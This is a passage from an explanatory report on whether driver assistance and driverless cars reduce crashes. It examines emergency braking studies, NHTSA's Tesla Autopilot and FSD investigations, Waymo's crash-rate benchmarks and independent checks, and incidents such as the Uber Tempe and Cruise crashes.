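The method could overstate the benefit of AEB if cars that brake suddenly get hit from behind more often. PARTS cites earlier comparisons based on miles driven that support the method. The researchers knew only whether a car had AEB, not whether the driver had left it on, which probably makes the estimate too low.

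Automakers have an interest in the result, but the insurer-funded IIHS found something similar. Its study of pickup trucks in 25 states found that AEB cut rear-end crash rates by 43 percent, according to F&I and Showroom.

### The delayed federal rule

Almost every new car in the United States has AEB, because 20 automakers promised in 2016 to install it. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that they have kept that promise for heavier pickups and vans too. The promise set a low standard, though. A system could pass by slowing the car by 10 mph in either of two tests, one at 12 mph and the other at 25 mph.

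A much stricter federal rule, issued in 2024, requires cars to avoid hitting other vehicles at up to 62 mph and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for major automakers from September 2029 to September 2031. According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, 2025 models had trouble in preliminary tests at high speed and in low light. The agency also asked for data on false alarms, since a car that brakes hard for no reason can cause a crash.

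*Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and dangerous. The delay would probably harm pedestrians most, because existing systems already prevent about half of rear-end crashes but few collisions with pedestrians.

### Does continuous steering add anything?

Researchers isolate the effect of partial automation by comparing cars of the same model with different equipment. Some have only emergency systems, while others can also follow the car ahead and stay centered in the lane. If partial automation prevents crashes, the second group should crash less often.

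The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister organization of IIHS, studied this using insurance claims. An early HLDI bulletin concluded that Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, a partial automation system, was preventing crashes. In later results, Nissan Rogues with collision warning and AEB had 8 percent fewer claims for damage to other vehicles, but ProPILOT Assist brought no further reduction, according to CleanTechnica (2024).

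Automotive Dive points out that insurance claims do not show what kind of road a crash happened on, so they combine highway crashes with crashes on residential streets, where drivers seldom use partial automation. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, added police records to separate the two road types. BMWs with partial automation did not have significantly lower crash rates than BMWs with only lane departure prevention.

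Nissans with ProPILOT Assist crashed less on highways, but also on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or below, where drivers would rarely have it on. The most likely explanation is a difference between the buyers or the cars. For example, people who pay for the extra equipment may drive more carefully.

IIHS president David Harkey compared partial automation to "power windows or heated seats", which add convenience rather than safety (IIHS (2024)). The PARTS figures are consistent with this, because adding lane centering made almost no difference to how often cars left the road.

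None of these studies recorded when drivers had the system on, so they could have missed a real benefit. If drivers used it for a fifth of their highway miles and it halved their crashes on those miles, their highway crash rate would fall by only 10 percent. The BMWs and Nissans also date from 2013 to 2019, and newer systems may do better. The studies give no good reason to count partial automation as a safety feature, though they do not prove that it is useless.

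### What drivers do while the car steers

Partial automation could improve some parts of driving without reducing crashes if drivers pay less attention. Researchers from IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent cars to 20 drivers for a month. By the end, drivers whose cars had lane centering were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone. They were also 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove without assistance.

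In a later IIHS study, 14 people who had never used Tesla's Autopilot drove about 12,000 miles with it. The car issued 3,858 reminders to pay attention, about one every three miles. The drivers usually responded within a few seconds by nudging the wheel. As the weeks passed, they turned to other activities more often just before and after the reminders, which suggests that they had learned to clear the reminders without watching the road more closely.

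Both studies were small and neither measured crashes. But the drivers became less attentive with experience, so a short test drive could make partial automation look safer than it is.

### The death in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself while an employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. It was the first time an automated test car had killed a pedestrian. The NTSB reconstructed what the software did:

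1. About 5.6 seconds before the impact, the car's radar detected Herzberg. The software classified her as a vehicle.
2. It then kept changing its classification between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of her movement, so it never worked out that she was crossing the road. Uber had not programmed it to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks.
3. With 1.2 seconds left, it recognized that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before emergency maneuvers, to avoid reacting to false alarms.
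4. With 0.2 seconds left, the pause ended. The car sounded an alert and began to slow down, but it hit her at about 39 mph.

The car was going a little over 40 mph when it detected Herzberg. It would have covered about 350 feet in 5.6 seconds, roughly twice the distance an alert driver needs to stop. But the operator had been streaming a television show on a phone and looked up only about a second before the impact.

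Uber had also weakened the supervision. It had recently cut the operators in each car from two to one. A camera filmed the operators, but managers rarely checked the recordings. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight and risk assessment as contributing factors. The operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. Prosecutors did not charge the company.

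Volvo had also equipped the car with its own automatic emergency braking (AEB), which Uber turned off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with AEB on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three, so this simpler system would probably have saved her. Like Boeing with MCAS, Uber had counted on a person to correct its software within seconds.

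### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla sells the best-known partial automation. Autopilot keeps the car in its lane and controls its speed. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also makes turns and responds to traffic lights, but the driver has to supervise it at all times.

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles. By June 2022 it had found 16 such crashes, with 15 injuries and one death, and had widened the investigation to 830,000 cars (Fortune (2022)). It eventually reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly on.

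The agency set aside 489 of them because the data were insufficient, Autopilot was off, the other driver was at fault or the crash was otherwise unrelated. Teslarati quotes its breakdown of the other 467:

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to react to | 211 |
| The car left the road after the driver turned off the steering by accident | 111 |
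| The car left a slippery road | 145 |

In 78 crashes, drivers had at least five seconds to react but did not brake or steer in time, according to Engadget's *NHTSA concludes Tesla Autopilot investigation after linking the system to 14 deaths*. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's checks on drivers were too weak for a system that let them do so much, leaving a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do.

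In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, and added stronger warnings through a software update. The Washington Times (2024) reports that NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 but opened another into whether the recall had worked. One of the agency's concerns was that drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

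NHTSA did not compare the 956 crashes with the miles driven, so they cannot show whether Autopilot is more dangerous than ordinary driving. But in the 211 frontal crashes, both the car and the driver supervising it missed the same hazard.

### Full Self-Driving

In February 2023 Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars because FSD could break traffic laws, for example by going straight ahead from a turn-only lane. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation of similar behavior in an estimated 2.9 million cars. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Two months later, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) listed 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from Tesla and four media reports.

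Six of the crashes happened after FSD drove through a red light. In at least some, the car had stopped first, then pulled out. Several incidents occurred at the same intersection in Maryland, which suggests a repeatable software fault. Tesla has since taken action there. These failures are harder for a driver to catch than those in the Autopilot crashes. Drivers can see a parked fire truck several seconds ahead, but they have no reason to expect their own stopped car to enter an intersection against the light. NHTSA is therefore examining whether drivers had enough time to intervene.

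Another investigation concerns glare, fog and dust. Tesla began dropping radar in 2021, so FSD relies on cameras and on software that is supposed to detect when visibility is poor. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software either did not detect the problem or warned the driver only just before impact. Tesla estimated that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine. NHTSA also suspects that gaps in Tesla's data hid other crashes.

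Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that in March 2026 NHTSA upgraded that investigation, which now covers about 3.2 million cars, to the stage that usually precedes a recall. In July NHTSA asked Tesla about an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) says the drivers may not have known that FSD was impaired or that they had to step in. Bainbridge's advice that automation should fail in an obvious way applies directly to these crashes.

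According to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, Tesla reported 236 crashes involving its driver assistance in July 2026, a monthly record, and four were fatal. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, described two other fatal crashes in which Teslas had stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported further deaths in November. Tesla has withheld details that would help outsiders judge what went wrong.

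These counts are hard to interpret because they rise as more people use the system, and because companies must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. A Tesla that crashed into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman had been on Autopilot, but the NTSB found that the driver had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down (Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*).

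### Tesla's miles per crash

Tesla argues that its systems make driving much safer. For years it published quarterly figures on how far its cars traveled per crash. These are for the third quarter of 2025:

| | Miles per crash |
|---|---|
| Teslas using Autopilot | 6.36 million |
| Teslas not using Autopilot | 993,000 |
| All US vehicles | 702,000 |

Autopilot looks nine times as safe as the average driver, but the comparison is unfair in several ways:

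- **Roads:** drivers use Autopilot mostly on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile.
- **Cars:** the average American car is more than 12 years old, while most Teslas are newer and have AEB.
- **Drivers:** Tesla owners differ from other drivers in age and income.
- **Crashes:** Tesla counts crashes in which an airbag or similar restraint activated, while the national figure comes from police reports.

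Comparing Teslas only with other Teslas removes much of the difference in cars and crash definitions, but not the difference in roads. Noah Goodall, a transportation researcher in Virginia, tried to correct for that in *Normalizing crash risk of partially automated vehicles under sparse data* (2021). In Tesla's earlier figures, cars on Autopilot crashed 43 percent less often than Teslas using only emergency systems. After Goodall adjusted for the type of road, the difference shrank to 10 percent. After he also adjusted for drivers' ages, cars on Autopilot crashed 11 percent more often. He had to estimate the mix of roads and drivers from other sources, so the adjusted figures are best read as showing no clear difference.

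Goodall's adjustments would not erase the much larger gap in the 2025 figures. Together they roughly double Autopilot's relative crash rate, which would still leave it about three times as safe as driving a Tesla without it. That estimate is very rough, because the comparison group is different and drivers may now use Autopilot on different roads. Drivers may also turn the system off in heavy rain or confusing roadworks, so a crash there counts against manual driving, and it is hard to correct for these choices.

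Tesla has answered some of these criticisms. It counts a crash against the system if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact, so a crash still counts if the driver took over at the last moment. Since November 2025 it has published separate figures for FSD on highways and on other roads, and has compared FSD with manually driven Teslas.

Tesla says FSD has nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter by a critic of the company. Motorhead calculates that FSD's record is getting worse. In the first nine months of 2026, crashes in which Tesla's driver assistance was on and an airbag deployed rose to 950, about 2.7 times as many as a year earlier. Motorhead says crashes grew faster than miles and points to an increase in city driving from 36 to 42 percent of FSD's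 miles. Even if every crash happened in the city, that shift would raise the crash rate by only about 17 percent, so most of the increase must come from more driving, a real decline in safety or better reporting.

Even a fair comparison would measure the driver and the software together. If a driver stops FSD from running a red light, those miles count as crash-free, so the figures do not show how safe the software would be on its own.

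Outsiders would need Tesla's mileage by system and road type to do much better. In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA asked for monthly mileage for each driving mode and model, which would help.

### Can the car keep its driver alert?

Most partial automation checks that the driver is paying attention. Some cars detect slight turns of the steering wheel, which a driver can produce by resting a hand on it while looking at a phone. Others use a camera to track the driver's face and eyes, which is a more direct test. If the driver ignores the warnings, a well-designed system makes them louder, then slows the car and disables the automation for the rest of the trip.

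Few systems met that standard when IIHS first rated them in March 2024. It judged 11 of 14 poor, two marginal and one acceptable. Some let drivers look away for too long, and others kept working when the driver's seat belt was undone.

Better driver monitoring could have helped in roughly 45 percent, at most, of the Autopilot crashes that NHTSA classified. In 211 of those 467 crashes, an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Monitoring would have helped less on slippery roads or when drivers turned off Autopilot's steering without realizing it. It also would not have prevented all 211, because a camera can check where drivers are looking but not whether they understand what they see.

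Monitoring also has to lead to action. Uber had a camera pointed at its operator in Tempe, but nobody was watching the footage and the car did not react to it. A system that detected the operator's phone use could have sounded an alarm or stopped the car long before it reached Herzberg.

Better driver monitoring is therefore worth requiring wherever automakers sell partial automation, but it can only restore attention that the automation has reduced, not give a driver more time to react when Full Self-Driving pulls out at a red light. Automatic emergency braking avoids most of this problem because the driver keeps driving.

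## Are cars safer with no driver at all?

A car with no driver eliminates the risk of inattentive supervision. It has to handle every situation that arises within the area and conditions its company has chosen, or stop if it can't. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, has the longest public record of this kind of driving. Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its robotaxis had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

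### Waymo's figures

In the peer-reviewed study *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving. They sorted crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

Waymo has since extended the comparison to nearly five times as many miles. The table shows roughly how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo publishes, and the last column allows for chance variation in Waymo's crash count.

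| Crashes in which | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Difference | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone was seriously injured or killed | 58 | 3 | 95 percent fewer | 85 to 99 percent |
| An airbag inflated in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82 percent fewer | 77 to 86 percent |
| Anyone was injured | 1,024 | 183 | 82 percent fewer | 79 to 85 percent |

These figures count every crash involving a Waymo, whoever was at fault. The reduction varies greatly by type of crash:

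| Type of injury crash | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96 percent fewer |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48 percent fewer |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93 percent fewer |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97 percent fewer |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86 percent fewer |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82 percent fewer |

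Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, mostly because other drivers run into its cars. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) studied federal crash reports from all driverless operators and found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit about eight times as often as they hit another vehicle. Human-driven cars were hit as often as they hit another vehicle.

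Driverless cars might provoke such crashes by braking when the driver behind doesn't expect it. If so, they should get hit from behind more often than other cars. Teoh and colleagues at the insurance institute found that Waymo's cars got hit 40 percent less often per mile than cars with human drivers, but Waymo had only 13 such crashes, so the true rates could be about the same.

### How to build a human benchmark

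The expected number of human crashes is an estimate, and the result depends on it. Waymo builds it in four steps:

1. It takes police-reported crashes and total mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways.
2. It gives more weight to the parts of each county where its own cars drive most. Dense city centers have more crashes per mile than suburbs.
3. It counts vehicles in crashes, not crashes. When two human drivers collide, both have had a crash, just as a Waymo has if it hits someone else's car. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so counting crashes would make human drivers look nearly twice as safe as they are.
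4. It raises the human injury figure to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. It makes no such adjustment for airbag or serious-injury crashes.

Without the last step, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74 percent lower.

The weighting by area makes more difference. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues used 1.27, because they made no adjustment for unreported crashes and included Oakland and other places around the bay. Waymo's choice is probably fairer, since its cars drove mostly in the city. Waymo's San Francisco rate, also 0.67, is 47 percent below even the lower benchmark. That comparison is biased against Waymo, because its count includes minor injuries that the police would never hear about.

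### An outside check

Waymo employees wrote the 2025 study and maintain the newer figures. The company says that anyone can download its data and repeat the analysis, and that federal rules require it to report its crashes.

Teoh and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by another method. They read the federal reports on driverless crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each crash, ignoring damage to expensive sensors. At least two of the three researchers had to agree. They then compared the crashes that met this test, including doubtful ones, with police-reported crashes by human drivers.

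| | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Miles, excluding freeways | 50 million | 222 billion |
| Vehicles in crashes | 64 | 901,525 |
| Per million miles | 1.28 | 4.06 |

Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower than that of human drivers, with a 95 percent range of 60 to 75 percent. For injury crashes it was 81 percent lower. There were too few crashes with cyclists to tell whether Waymo did better or worse than human drivers.

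Waymo had 76 percent fewer crashes per mile in Phoenix and 71 percent fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent fewer in San Francisco. In Austin it had slightly more, based on just two crashes. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that the San Francisco result might reflect inconsistent reporting to the police. Waymo's injury crash rate there was 76 percent lower, which supports that explanation because people report injuries more reliably than minor damage.

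The check is not fully independent. Teoh and colleagues had to rely on Waymo's mileage figures and its descriptions of its crashes, and two of the three had worked with Waymo researchers on a checklist for such studies. But they made the decisive judgments themselves, and Waymo would have had to misstate its mileage or hide crashes on a large scale to produce a gap this wide.

Insurance claims offer another test, because liability claims depend on who caused the damage. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a study of 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), the study found that Waymo's cars had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers.

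### Empty cars and easy roads

Robotaxis often drive with nobody inside, so fewer people can get hurt in a crash. Of the 64 Waymos in Teoh and colleagues' comparison, 31 were empty. Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42 percent of the difference in how often crashes of driverless and human-driven cars injure someone.

Having fewer people in the car affects how harmful a crash is, so it can explain only part of the drop in injuries per mile. Crashes that set off airbags are a useful check because a Waymo's airbags inflate whether or not it has passengers, and those crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did.

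Robotaxis also add traffic when they drive empty. If a robotaxi drove one empty mile for every mile with a passenger, each trip would involve twice the driving, and an 82 percent lower crash rate per mile would reduce injury crashes per trip by only 64 percent.

Waymo's record also comes from a limited set of roads. None of its current cities gets much snow, and the comparisons leave out freeways. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo's cars spend more time on slow streets, that would make their crashes milder. Darkness may put Waymo at a disadvantage, since 41 percent of its crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent for human drivers. Neither comparison adjusts for time of day, although driving is riskier late at night.

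The figures are therefore evidence of how safe Waymo's cars are on the streets where they drive now, but not much evidence of how safe they would be in a Minneapolis snowstorm or on a highway at 70 mph.

### Is the average driver the right standard?

The figures for human drivers include people who are drunk, texting or falling asleep. Streetsblog USA considers the average driver far too low a standard. Teoh and colleagues accept that outperforming the average driver does not make a car "safe", but they regard it as a legitimate comparison with how people really drive.

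Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so researchers can't calculate their crash rate directly. If impaired and distracted drivers caused half of all injury crashes while driving very few of the miles, the rate for everyone else would be half the average, and Waymo's would still be 64 percent lower than that.

The age of the car matters too, since Waymo's fleet is newer than most vehicles on the road. Swiss Re's study compared Waymo with recent human-driven models, which are more likely to have emergency braking and other driver assistance. Waymo had 86 percent fewer property damage claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims than these cars did, almost the same gap as with vehicles in general.

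### The people on the other end of the line

A driverless car can still get human help. When a Waymo encounters something it can't interpret, it can send a question to a remote agent, who looks at the scene and gives it more information. Waymo says the car remains responsible for the driving, and cites an outside audit of the program.

The crash figures therefore measure the safety of the cars and the agents together. That is a fair measure for passengers, who get both, but it doesn't show how safe the software would be if no agent answered.

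On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed thousands of them that day. But some cars requested confirmation from a human agent that it was safe to go. So many requests came in at once that the answers were delayed, and cars stopped in intersections and blocked traffic until Waymo suspended the service. Human drivers also struggle when traffic lights fail, but they don't have to wait for confirmation from a small group of agents.

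California has since tightened its rules. The new rules set standards for remote staff, according to Sierra Daily News, and require companies to respond to calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

### Deaths

Deaths are the hardest outcome to compare because they are rare per mile. A driverless fleet would need to travel about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it was no worse than a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This estimate uses the 3/*n* rule of thumb for records with no accidents.

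Waymo has driven almost that far, but people have died in crashes involving its cars. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, killing a person in another car. That September a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo, and another vehicle then hit the rider, who died. The Waymo seems to have done little wrong in either crash, but both deaths count in this comparison because the figures for human drivers also include those who did nothing wrong. With two deaths instead of none, the distance needed rises from 275 million miles to about 580 million.

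The national death rate, however, is a poor match for these counts. It includes freeways and counts deaths, whereas Waymo's record counts every fatal crash involving one of its vehicles. Teoh and colleagues' data are a closer match. On ordinary streets in Waymo's cities, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over the distance Waymo has covered.

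Waymo has counted three crashes with a death or serious injury, so it can have had at most one more fatal crash, apart from any for which it has not yet obtained a police report. If its cars were only as safe as human drivers, they would have had a 6 percent chance of two or fewer fatal crashes and a 15 percent chance of three or fewer. The record is encouraging but does not yet prove that driverless cars prevent deaths. Waymo also says it has driven too few miles to prove this, and cites its simulated reruns of fatal crashes in Chandler instead.

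### Mistakes that people seldom make

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the type of collision and pulled the car over to the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet. Almost any human driver would have known a person was under the car.

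Cruise did not fully report the dragging to NHTSA at first, so a legal duty to report crashes does not guarantee that regulators learn what happened. California took away Cruise's driverless permits, according to a California State Assembly paper, and General Motors later closed the robotaxi business.

Drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out. The school district in Austin recorded 19 violations by Waymos, including one in which a car stopped and then moved off while a student was crossing. Waymo said it had corrected the software in every car by mid-November 2025. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the correction worked, because most of the violations it had identified happened after it was made. Waymo says it has had no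 citations for this since March, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). NHTSA is separately investigating a Waymo that hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica in January, causing minor injuries.

Waymo's cars have had similar difficulty on freeways. After incidents in Phoenix and the Bay Area in April and May 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles and kept them off freeways until it could update the software (eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*). The cars returned to freeways, and on November 9 three of them drove into a closed construction zone on Highway 101. Another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California banned Waymo from the state's freeways starting November 11, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto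 (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway trips everywhere.

Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts 11 such incidents with closed lanes between October 1 and November 9, none of which caused a collision or an injury. In response, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, which for now only bars them from freeways. A second recall covers the same vehicles because they did not always stay stopped when a police officer signaled them to. Waymo had no remedy for that problem at the end of November.

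These failures have so far hurt very few people, and any injuries they cause on ordinary streets would appear in Waymo's crash rate, so they do not cancel its advantage. But passing a school bus counts as a crash only when the car hits someone, so cars can repeat a dangerous error for a long time without affecting the crash rate. The failures also weaken one argument for replacing drivers, that a company can correct a mistake in every car at once, because the violations continued after Waymo sent its correction to every car.

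### Tesla, Zoox and China

Nobody can calculate comparable crash rates for the other American companies, because they have to report crashes but not miles. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Some companies also black out the descriptions that Teoh and colleagues needed to judge how serious a crash was.

Tesla's robotaxis began carrying paying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the car who could stop it. The safety record from those miles depends on both the software and the employee, much as the record of Tesla's supervised system depends on both the software and the driver. A fair count would have to separate those miles from miles driven with nobody on board in charge of the car.

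Baidu's Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide, China's main operators, also run large driverless services. But China has no public database of driverless crashes like the American one, so outsiders cannot check how their safety compares with that of Waymo or human drivers in China.

The little evidence available suggests that safety can differ greatly between companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early driverless trips in San Francisco and found a higher crash rate for Cruise than for Waymo, though the two had driven less than two million miles combined. Waymo's results are therefore not evidence that another company's cars are safe. Teoh and colleagues want regulators to require companies to report mileage by month and place, with separate figures for supervised and driverless operation, so that anyone could compare companies.

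### Why airliners are different

Waymo's record is the best evidence that a machine can be safer than the people it replaces, but it is only weak evidence about airliners, for two reasons.

A driverless car that can't handle a situation can usually stop. The power cut and the Cruise crash show that stopping is not always enough, and a car that stops on a freeway is itself in danger. But on most city streets stopping is tolerable, and it gives a remote agent time to help. An airliner over the ocean may be hours from a runway, so its software would have to keep flying the plane despite whatever had gone wrong.

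Airline pilots also have to pass medical checks and regular simulator tests, and they fly in pairs, whereas anyone with a license can drive alone after a bad night's sleep. The table converts both records to hours, assuming cars average 30 mph and flights last two hours.

| | Human drivers in Waymo's cities | Crews of large jets |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal crashes or accidents | 2.2 per 100 million vehicle miles | 0.11 per million flights |
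| Hours of driving or flying for each one | about 1.5 million | about 18 million |

By this rough measure, airline crews go about twelve times as long between fatal accidents as human drivers do, though a single airliner accident can kill hundreds of people. An automated system that had one fatal accident every five million hours would have less than a third as many fatal accidents per hour as human drivers, but more than three times as many as airline crews.

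Proving that such a system was safe enough would also be much harder. At 30 mph, Waymo's 271 million miles amount to about nine million hours. If pilotless airliners flew that long without a fatal accident, their true fatal accident rate could still be six times that of today's jets. Waymo built its record in small cars at city speeds, where most of its failures blocked a street or dented a bumper. An airline would have to start with planes full of passengers or heavy freighters flying over people's homes.
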